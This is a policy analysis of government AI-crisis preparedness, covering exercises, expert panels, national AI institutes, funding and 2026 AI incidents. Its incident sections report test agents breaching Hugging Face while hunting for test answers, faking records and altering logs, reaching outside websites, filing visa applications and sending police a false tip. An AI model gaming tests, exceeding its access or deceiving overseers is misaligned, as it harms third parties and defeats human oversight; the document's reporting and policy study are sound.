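The officials spent much of their time debating whether they had a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on its developer. Acting against that developer also meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong product. This conflict of interest deserves more attention in the proposals for joint AGI projects, where the governments responsible for safety would also own the laboratory.

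They also disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Afterwards, their priorities included agreed thresholds for escalation, their own technical staff and regular information from developers. Governments could obtain some of that information without a new law by making disclosure a condition of public funding and contracts.

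The American players in Robot Insurgency mostly asked who had attacked them, while the Europeans asked whether the attacks were serious enough to need a cabinet response. This difference probably had little to do with national character, since the European scenario identified the attackers as criminals and its players didn't need to ask who they were.

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of the House of Representatives. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Defense One (2026), which appears to cover the same exercise, describes attacks on logistics, a misinformation campaign and a final scenario in which attackers trick an AI system into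 following malicious instructions. An AI opponent can respond to moves the organisers did not expect. But past hacking is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave if it thought an American company was about to build AGI.

Some governments have organised exercises themselves. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day session in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on that session to urge governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber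 Tabletop Exercise Series*, the lessons go into a playbook for working together in a real incident. CISA's exercises are narrower than RAND's, but they have the advantage that participants would also use the playbook.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

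Much of this planning is educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. For much the same reason, Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis. If officials have nothing ready, the companies' drafts may be the only detailed ones available.

### How the scenario affects the answer

The people who write a scenario largely determine what players will ask for. *Infinite Potential* acknowledges this for Robot Insurgency, in which Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control. Players wanted a way to fight a rogue AI because the second turn contained one. Their request is poor evidence that a rogue AI is likely, though shutting down machines would be difficult whoever was behind the attack.

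*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of emergency planning that focused too narrowly on particular threats. The United States once based its national planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards countering terrorism. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners failed to anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without having symptoms.

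Their remedy is to choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. They consider four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and write one scenario for each of the eight combinations. The planners then judge how useful each government capability would be in each scenario.

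In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so they treat the results as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might adopt. But when they counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. If larger trials confirm this, a coordinating office would nearly always help, but a government would usually need other capabilities too.

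The pilot also suggests that existing agencies could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency with little special preparation, but are much less ready for loss of control or a concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of those required, so a government lacking just one of them could fail.

Casting players as ministers introduces another bias, because ministers tend to think of things that governments can do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to study what people and organizations outside government could contribute. For example, insurers and large customers could demand evidence of safety before doing business with a developer, and companies that use AI could name an executive responsible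 for it and keep a list of where they use it. The players in Robot Insurgency could have used such a list to answer one of the questions that stumped them.

### RAND's panel of 24 experts

In a crisis exercise, people act within an invented crisis, whereas in a Delphi study, experts judge a question directly. RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants answer separately and anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to dominate, but some participants may still move towards the majority view simply because most of the group holds it.

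In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to consider how desirable and feasible each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures was as a way to make developers reduce the risk of catastrophe. The three rounds took place online in January and February 2025, and RAND published the study in March 2026.

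Most categories came out as uncertain on both counts, and the experts became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

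The panel rated types of measures rather than institutions, so its ratings don't rank CAISI or a new emergency office, but they are relevant to the powers such a body might have. All three of the lowest-rated categories would need a public authority to enforce them, which is discouraging for proposals that rely on compulsory testing. A body that receives voluntary disclosures would fit the panel's first choice much better. Romanosky and colleagues suggest improving disclosure with legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued or prosecuted for looking for flaws. Similar protection for developers might help with the problem CNAS described, in which a company's lawyers advised against joint tests with the government.

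The ranking is not a reliable guide to what would work, because experts who expect Congress to do nothing will mark a federal law down as infeasible even if they think it would prevent a disaster. The panel was also small, so each member accounts for about 4 percentage points, and it met long before the AI incidents of 2026. Its judgement that progress might come from the states has held up well so far, since California and New York have both passed laws requiring developers to report incidents.

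### Larger groups of experts

A much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement, and that some risks require international coordination. In the study, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends. The harms they considered include financial losses and damage to privacy as well as deaths, so a catastrophic outcome would not necessarily involve mass death. The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors.

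The two groups answered different questions, so this result does not necessarily contradict that of RAND's panel. RAND asked Americans to assess particular measures, including their feasibility, while the international study began by asking how serious the risks were and who should deal with them. An expert could consistently believe that enforceable rules are necessary and that Washington will not pass them. If many experts believe both, the obstacle is political, and another panel on the size of the risk will not remove it.

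People with experience of national security also want oversight. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts for the Institute for Security and Technology (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Nearly half had served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, 2026). A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026).

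*85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that 93 per cent of respondents favoured regulation and 85 per cent wanted oversight before developers deploy their models. Respondents had little confidence that institutions could provide it.

They agreed much less about what form regulation should take. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about a quarter wanted federal requirements covering every sector, 31 per cent wanted separate requirements for each sector and 36 per cent wanted a mixture. The mixed approach led by about six people. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of around 9 percentage points, and this sample was not random, because the institute sought out people with relevant experience. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced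 AI, supported the survey. These limitations are unlikely to account for the broad support for some kind of oversight, but the survey cannot settle whether one central agency should provide it.

The respondents also warned against focusing too much on what is unique about AI. They expected basic cybersecurity failures to be the most common cause of problems such as stolen model weights and loss of control. This is a reason to give existing cybersecurity agencies more work, whatever new bodies a government creates.

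### What the public wants

Public opinion has the same gap between worry and support for a particular institution. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, present this as a finding about threats, and it should not be counted as support for an AI agency. Somebody who expects a Chinese attack might want a regulator, but might equally want a stronger military or faster American AI development. The players in Two Moonshots faced a similar threat and divided in this way.

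A question about "more oversight" would come closer, but it would still group together people who want very different things. One might want courts to hear lawsuits against developers, another might want state inspectors, and a third might want the United Nations to ban superintelligence. None of them would necessarily support a federal office that could demand documents from OpenAI.

Wording can also change the answer when the policy stays the same. In an American comparison from 1940, 54 per cent of people said the government should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75 per cent of a similar group said it should not allow them. A pollster could expect comparable differences between asking whether an agency should "forbid" the release of a dangerous AI model and whether it should "not allow" it. Answers would probably also depend on whether the poll described the agency as "independent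 experts" or "federal officials".

A more informative poll would name the body, describe one of its powers and mention a drawback of using it. For example, it could ask whether CAISI should be able to delay a new model by three months if that meant a foreign competitor might release one first. Half the respondents could receive a differently worded version, to show how much support depended on the wording.

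Polls taken in a calm period may also be poor predictors of public opinion in a crisis. The company executives in Curi's report expect the first serious disaster to turn an already wary public further against AI. Before choosing what to do, two of the groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to know how the public would react. Governments could find out some of this now by asking people whether they would accept a temporary internet shutdown, how long they could manage without card payments, and whose instructions they would believe.

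## The record of national bodies so far

The players in RAND's exercises wanted government experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model. Several countries have employed such experts since 2023 or 2024, and developers have fixed flaws the experts found. But none of the best-known institutes can take charge in an emergency. In the United States, so many agencies now share the work that a company with a problem to report may not know which one to contact first.

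### Institutes outside the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the science and technology department, and in 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It tests frontier models, funds research on controlling them and advises ministers. Developers can refuse its requests or delay meeting them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the institute access only afterwards.

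In December 2025 the institute published a review of its first two years of testing. Its staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, but some systems took far more effort than others. They needed about 10 minutes to find a method that worked on many kinds of harmful request for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

The EU AI Office has fewer testing specialists but much stronger legal powers behind it. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many work on research funding, industry support or other parts of the AI Act. The European Commission funds the office from its own budget and programmes. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever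 is higher. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the law still applies to the company.

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but developers' duties began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Its powers apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a dangerous model that a Californian company uses only in its own laboratory.

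Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. The institute had a few dozen staff in 2025 and mainly writes guides to testing. It has no power over developers, and Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had started with S$50 million. Neither country is home to a leading frontier developer, so a modest institute makes sense. The staff of such an institute can judge other countries' test results, even if they are rarely the first to see a new model.

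### One American institute with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce turned it into CAISI, which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency's AI centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, according to NSA (2026).

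The latest names follow an order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence", as *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported on 30 September. Most researchers use that term only for AI far more capable than people. The change could confuse negotiations, because a treaty banning superintelligence would also ban chatbots as the American government now uses the word.

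Under its second name, the institute did useful work with very little money. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI also published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, most recently in May 2026.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave an important part of the testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which are to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, mentioned reports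 that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

Governments have good reason to classify some results, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company would help attackers. But when all the results are secret, outside researchers cannot find mistakes in them, and voters cannot tell whether a testing programme is doing much testing.

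### The Pentagon committee and the White House accord

In the defence act that became law in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up, by April 2026, an AI Futures Steering Committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and propose how the armed forces should adopt it and manage its risks. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.

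Very few public bodies have AGI in their legal mandate. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* summarises the dispute over whether the proposed committee should. Supporters say the United States should prepare before a breakthrough. Critics say AGI is an undefined goal that distracts the country from using today's AI, as China is doing. Both sides treat AGI mainly as a contest with China. A committee with that outlook may plan well for a Chinese breakthrough but do little to prepare for an accident at an American company.

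In late September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives, who signed what the administration calls the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Six frontier developers are part of it, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but that gives nobody a way to enforce it.

The companies may also get permission to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American finance has had one for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the business. It has this power because the law makes most brokers join and a federal regulator supervises it. Without such a law, an AI version could expel a company but not stop it from operating.

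### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
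- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service.

The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also belong to the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Their membership gives it something close to the direct access to the President that several American proposals recommended. Including Kupor was also sensible, since hiring is one of the government's main problems. But Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It has to rely on the powers of its members' own departments.

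Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days from then to produce a report. The report is due by 12 February 2027 and should cover the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. The task force has also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on threats to computer networks and essential services, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

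The first meeting divided up some work but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, while Michael will build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic test model filed visa applications on a live government website.

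A day after the meeting, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under them, companies should give an agent only the access it needs, build ways to stop it quickly, rehearse incidents, and notify the government when one happens. Companies should also assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them.

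The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies even if the agent is still in testing and nobody outside the company is affected, so it covers the unreleased models that several earlier proposals for incident reporting leave out. The three agencies also want reports of near-misses, which are a separate category.

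The definition of a control incident depends on whether anyone gave the agent its instructions. If a hacker tricked the agent, the event is not primarily a control incident. This distinction is useful for finding the cause later, but a company may not know in the first hour whether someone instructed the agent, so it would do better to report the event first and classify it afterwards.

The engineer's Friday-evening discovery about pathogens would not count as a control incident, because the model does what its user asks, so the company would need Michael's reporting system. If an agent in testing had copied its own weights to an outside server, the company might end up informing CAISSI, the NSA, CISA and the task force, and voluntary guidance cannot put any of them in charge of the response.

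### The job nobody holds

Existing bodies do parts of most of the five jobs of a preparedness body.

| | Track | Test | Plan | Respond | Deal with other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | Yes | If developers agree | Research only | No | Through other institutes |
| CAISSI | Yes, on a small budget | If developers agree | Voluntary guidance | Receives reports | Mostly on standards |
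| EU AI Office | Yes | Can compel | For models on the EU market | Can have a model restricted or recalled | Mostly within the EU |
| Japan's institute | Partly | Mostly writes guides | No | No | Through other institutes |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | For the military | No | For the military | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Has commissioned a study | No | Report due in February 2027 | Is designing a reporting system | No announced role |

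No institution is fully responsible for responding to AI incidents, which requires receiving the warning, deciding how serious it is, and having the legal authority to contain the system. The EU comes closest because it can have a model taken off the market, but a recall would not stop anyone from using stolen weights, or stop an agent that has already copied itself to other computers. Those cases would fall to national police, cybersecurity and defence agencies, which the EU's AI Office does not command.

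CISA has some of the right experience, since it already helps companies defend critical infrastructure. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency gave its staff internal guidance on major risks, national preparedness and its own ability to respond. The plan covers cyber and infrastructure threats in general, so it would help with an AI-enabled attack on a water company, but less with a model that escapes from a laboratory and does not attack anything for a month.

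Talks with rival governments are another weak point, since the institutes talk mainly to one another. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations includes dialogue with China among the priorities for the new task force. Foreign ministries are the obvious bodies to lead that dialogue, whereas no existing ministry would naturally take charge of a runaway AI system.

### Money and pay

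CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two. A loan from a federal technology fund raised its working budget to about $15 million. Almost everyone who has estimated how much it needs has given a higher figure.

| Source of the figure | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation plus the loan | About $15 million |
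| House bill to make CAISI permanent | $20 million |
| IFP's minimum | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its tasks | $84 million |
| The House bill's sponsor | Nearly $100 million |

IFP, a Washington think tank, based its estimates on the tasks that the Trump administration gave CAISI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. By those estimates, CAISI could run basic tests and write baseline standards with $26 million, but it could not add incident response to industry standards. The President's request is only slightly above $26 million, and officials prepared it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well AI could carry out large cyberattacks. Even if Congress grants the whole request, CAISI may still be unable to do the incident response work.

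IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget. If Britain spends £66 million, that figure looks too high, and the American equivalent would be roughly $350 million. Even the lower figure is more than 20 times what CAISI had.

Most of the money would go to staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee, near the top of the normal federal scale, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. Senior researchers would need special arrangements to be paid above that scale. Britain's institute was advertising technical posts at up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is generous for the civil service but far below what a leading developer can offer.

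Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios wants talented people to serve limited tours of duty. These tours would bring in current knowledge, although someone who expects to return to OpenAI in two years may hesitate to displease the company. The House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because CAISI's exact needs were not yet known. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported the amendment, so party disagreement does not explain the small budget.

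### Changing governments and overlapping duties

The British and American institutes both survived a change of government, though both lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The White House disrupted CAISI, the American institute, more seriously in June 2026, in the middle of a presidential term, when it moved some of the testing elsewhere.

A law would make such changes harder. The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026. The bill also provides for an apparently optional study of whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department and what further authority it needs (House Science Committee, 2026). But even with a permanent name and $20 million, the institute could lose its most important work to an executive order.

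Overlapping duties have already caused trouble. When Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA still did not have access to Mythos, even though it helps defend the country's critical infrastructure. Evidently, a developer's agreement with one part of government does not give every official who needs a model access to it.

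Planning has also been slow. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), directed the government to build AI into its existing incident response plans. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants the following May and published the findings in November. More than 15 months after the plan, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown more than thirteenfold in that time.

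### Whether a regulator would have done better

Some people think light, voluntary bodies have worked better than a regulator would have, and they can draw several good arguments from the record. Companies let CAISI test their models because they expect to learn something. Budd calls CAISI's experts a trusted resource for American AI companies. When CAISI's staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had good reason to fix them at once and no reason to contest the finding, whereas it would have sent a regulator's letter about the same flaws to its lawyers first.

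Voluntary bodies can also act sooner. The three American agencies published their practices while the task force was still designing its reporting system, and the agencies can revise those practices whenever the technology changes. The EU took two years to go from passing a law to enforcing it. A regulator created in 2023 might have spent its first years writing rules for chatbots and then had to start again for agents.

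The best argument is that a company that fears a fine will probably report less, and later. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same facts. The task force already has this problem, because one of its leaders runs the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers.

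Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. Pilots have a particular reason to report, because the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. This incentive works only because the regulator could otherwise impose the penalty, so an AI agency that cannot penalise anyone could not offer it.

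The two approaches are also hard to compare fairly. No government had a working regulator for frontier AI before August 2026, so there is no earlier regulatory record to compare with that of the voluntary bodies. Companies announce the voluntary bodies' successes, but incidents that a company misses or chooses not to disclose go unrecorded. Even a company willing to report incidents can detect them late. Anthropic, for example, took until late September to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police in July.

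The record therefore supports voluntary cooperation on testing, where the company and the government both want to find the flaw. It gives much less support to relying on goodwill in an emergency, when the government may want a model shut down and the company may want to keep it running. A government could separate its testers from its enforcers, as aviation does, by giving a different office the power to demand reports and order containment. The testers would keep the companies' trust, and officials would already have the legal authority they needed when an emergency began.

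## How governments handled the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from several companies entered computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, but the incidents tested whether officials would hear about a problem in time to act. With a few exceptions, officials seem to have learned of the incidents from the victims, or at about the same time as the public.

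### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, and according to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had removed some of their safeguards to measure what they could do, and had meant to keep them off the internet.

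Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that staff had detected it that week and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) identifies the law enforcement agency as the FBI.

OpenAI had missed several chances to notice sooner. According to its technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they decided they did not need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, they took a compromised system offline, and testing resumed two days later. One team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp how important this was.

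On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI had realised on 16 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. The four-day difference mattered little to Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack, but it would matter a great deal under a law whose deadlines run from the moment of discovery.

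By 23 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). It is less clear whom OpenAI itself told. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked whether the company had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August, six weeks after the disclosure, named none.

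The companies contained the incidents themselves. OpenAI had shut down the family of models involved by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main one. CyberScoop reports that five Democratic senators called the Trump administration too passive in this case and overbearing when the Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The government could evidently restrict a model when it wanted to, but an order limiting who may use a model would not obviously stop a company from testing it.

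When Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. A government response team would face the same problem, so an emergency office would need to arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

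### Agents on other people's websites

Hugging Face had a security team, but hardly anyone was watching some of the other sites that OpenAI's agents used. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A group called the Nightingale Collective published the evidence on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, dates to May. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found at least 12 more affected websites within days.

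In August, former officials warned that federal agencies were unlikely to escape accidental AI breaches, partly because of their ageing networks and reliance on contractors (Nextgov/FCW, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026). On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, as well as Census Bureau data. It found no sign that they had entered accounts, seen private data or changed anything (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

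The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

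Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research on public pages, and an agency would learn very little from a report on every visit. The attempted hack was worth reporting even though it failed, for the same reason that aviation investigators study near misses. OpenAI says it notifies organisations when it identifies a possible impact on their systems, so the company decides what counts as an impact. An agency that sees strange traffic may also be unable to tell whose AI agent caused it, so it would help if one office could ask all the developers to check their records at once.

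### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest case was in April, according to Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, so Anthropic took at least three months to find and publish it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured.

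The first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more cases. The effort was creditable, but it shows that even a willing company can find incidents late. A deadline that starts at discovery does not cover the months before a company begins looking.

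On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute was the first to report the incident because it was running the test, and it had deliberately given the model internet access. Government testers evidently need the same precautions as companies and a duty to report their own accidents to someone outside their organisation.

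In two further Anthropic cases, a test model submitted visa applications and another model sent the police a false tip. Officials had the evidence in their own records, but they may not have known that an AI had produced it. The Super Intelligence Force's warning about delayed notification was reasonable, but "delayed" is vague without a fixed number of hours and an agreed starting point.

### What the reporting laws required

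California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The Hugging Face breach shows how much these deadlines depend on when the reporting period begins.

| If the clock had started on | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when agents had reached the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
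| 27 June, the first security alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, the second alert | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July fell well within both the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines if they are counted from 20 July. If they are counted from 5 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report to officials three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, while a 15-day rule would have required one a week after the break-in ended. A short deadline is therefore most useful if it applies to a serious containment failure, before the developer knows whether anyone outside has been harmed.

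California said that none of these deadlines applied. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from its Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why it was at least doubtful that a report was required. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

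When Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Investigators from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had faked records and tried to alter logs, according to Casar's letter. This strengthens the case for deception, but the evidence came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing. Under the law, a developer thus does not have to report an incident until it has established the most disputed facts about it. New York's shorter deadline would not fix this, because the state uses the same definition.

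The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow rule by arguing that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair concern, but Arnold and Llerena have a good answer. They point out that the laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so covering many more events would add little work for companies. A developer could send a brief notice at once and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

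SB 53 has a second channel, through which large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries at least cover unreleased models, but an agent could break out and do damage long before the next one was due. The law also exempts the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the system works. The chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

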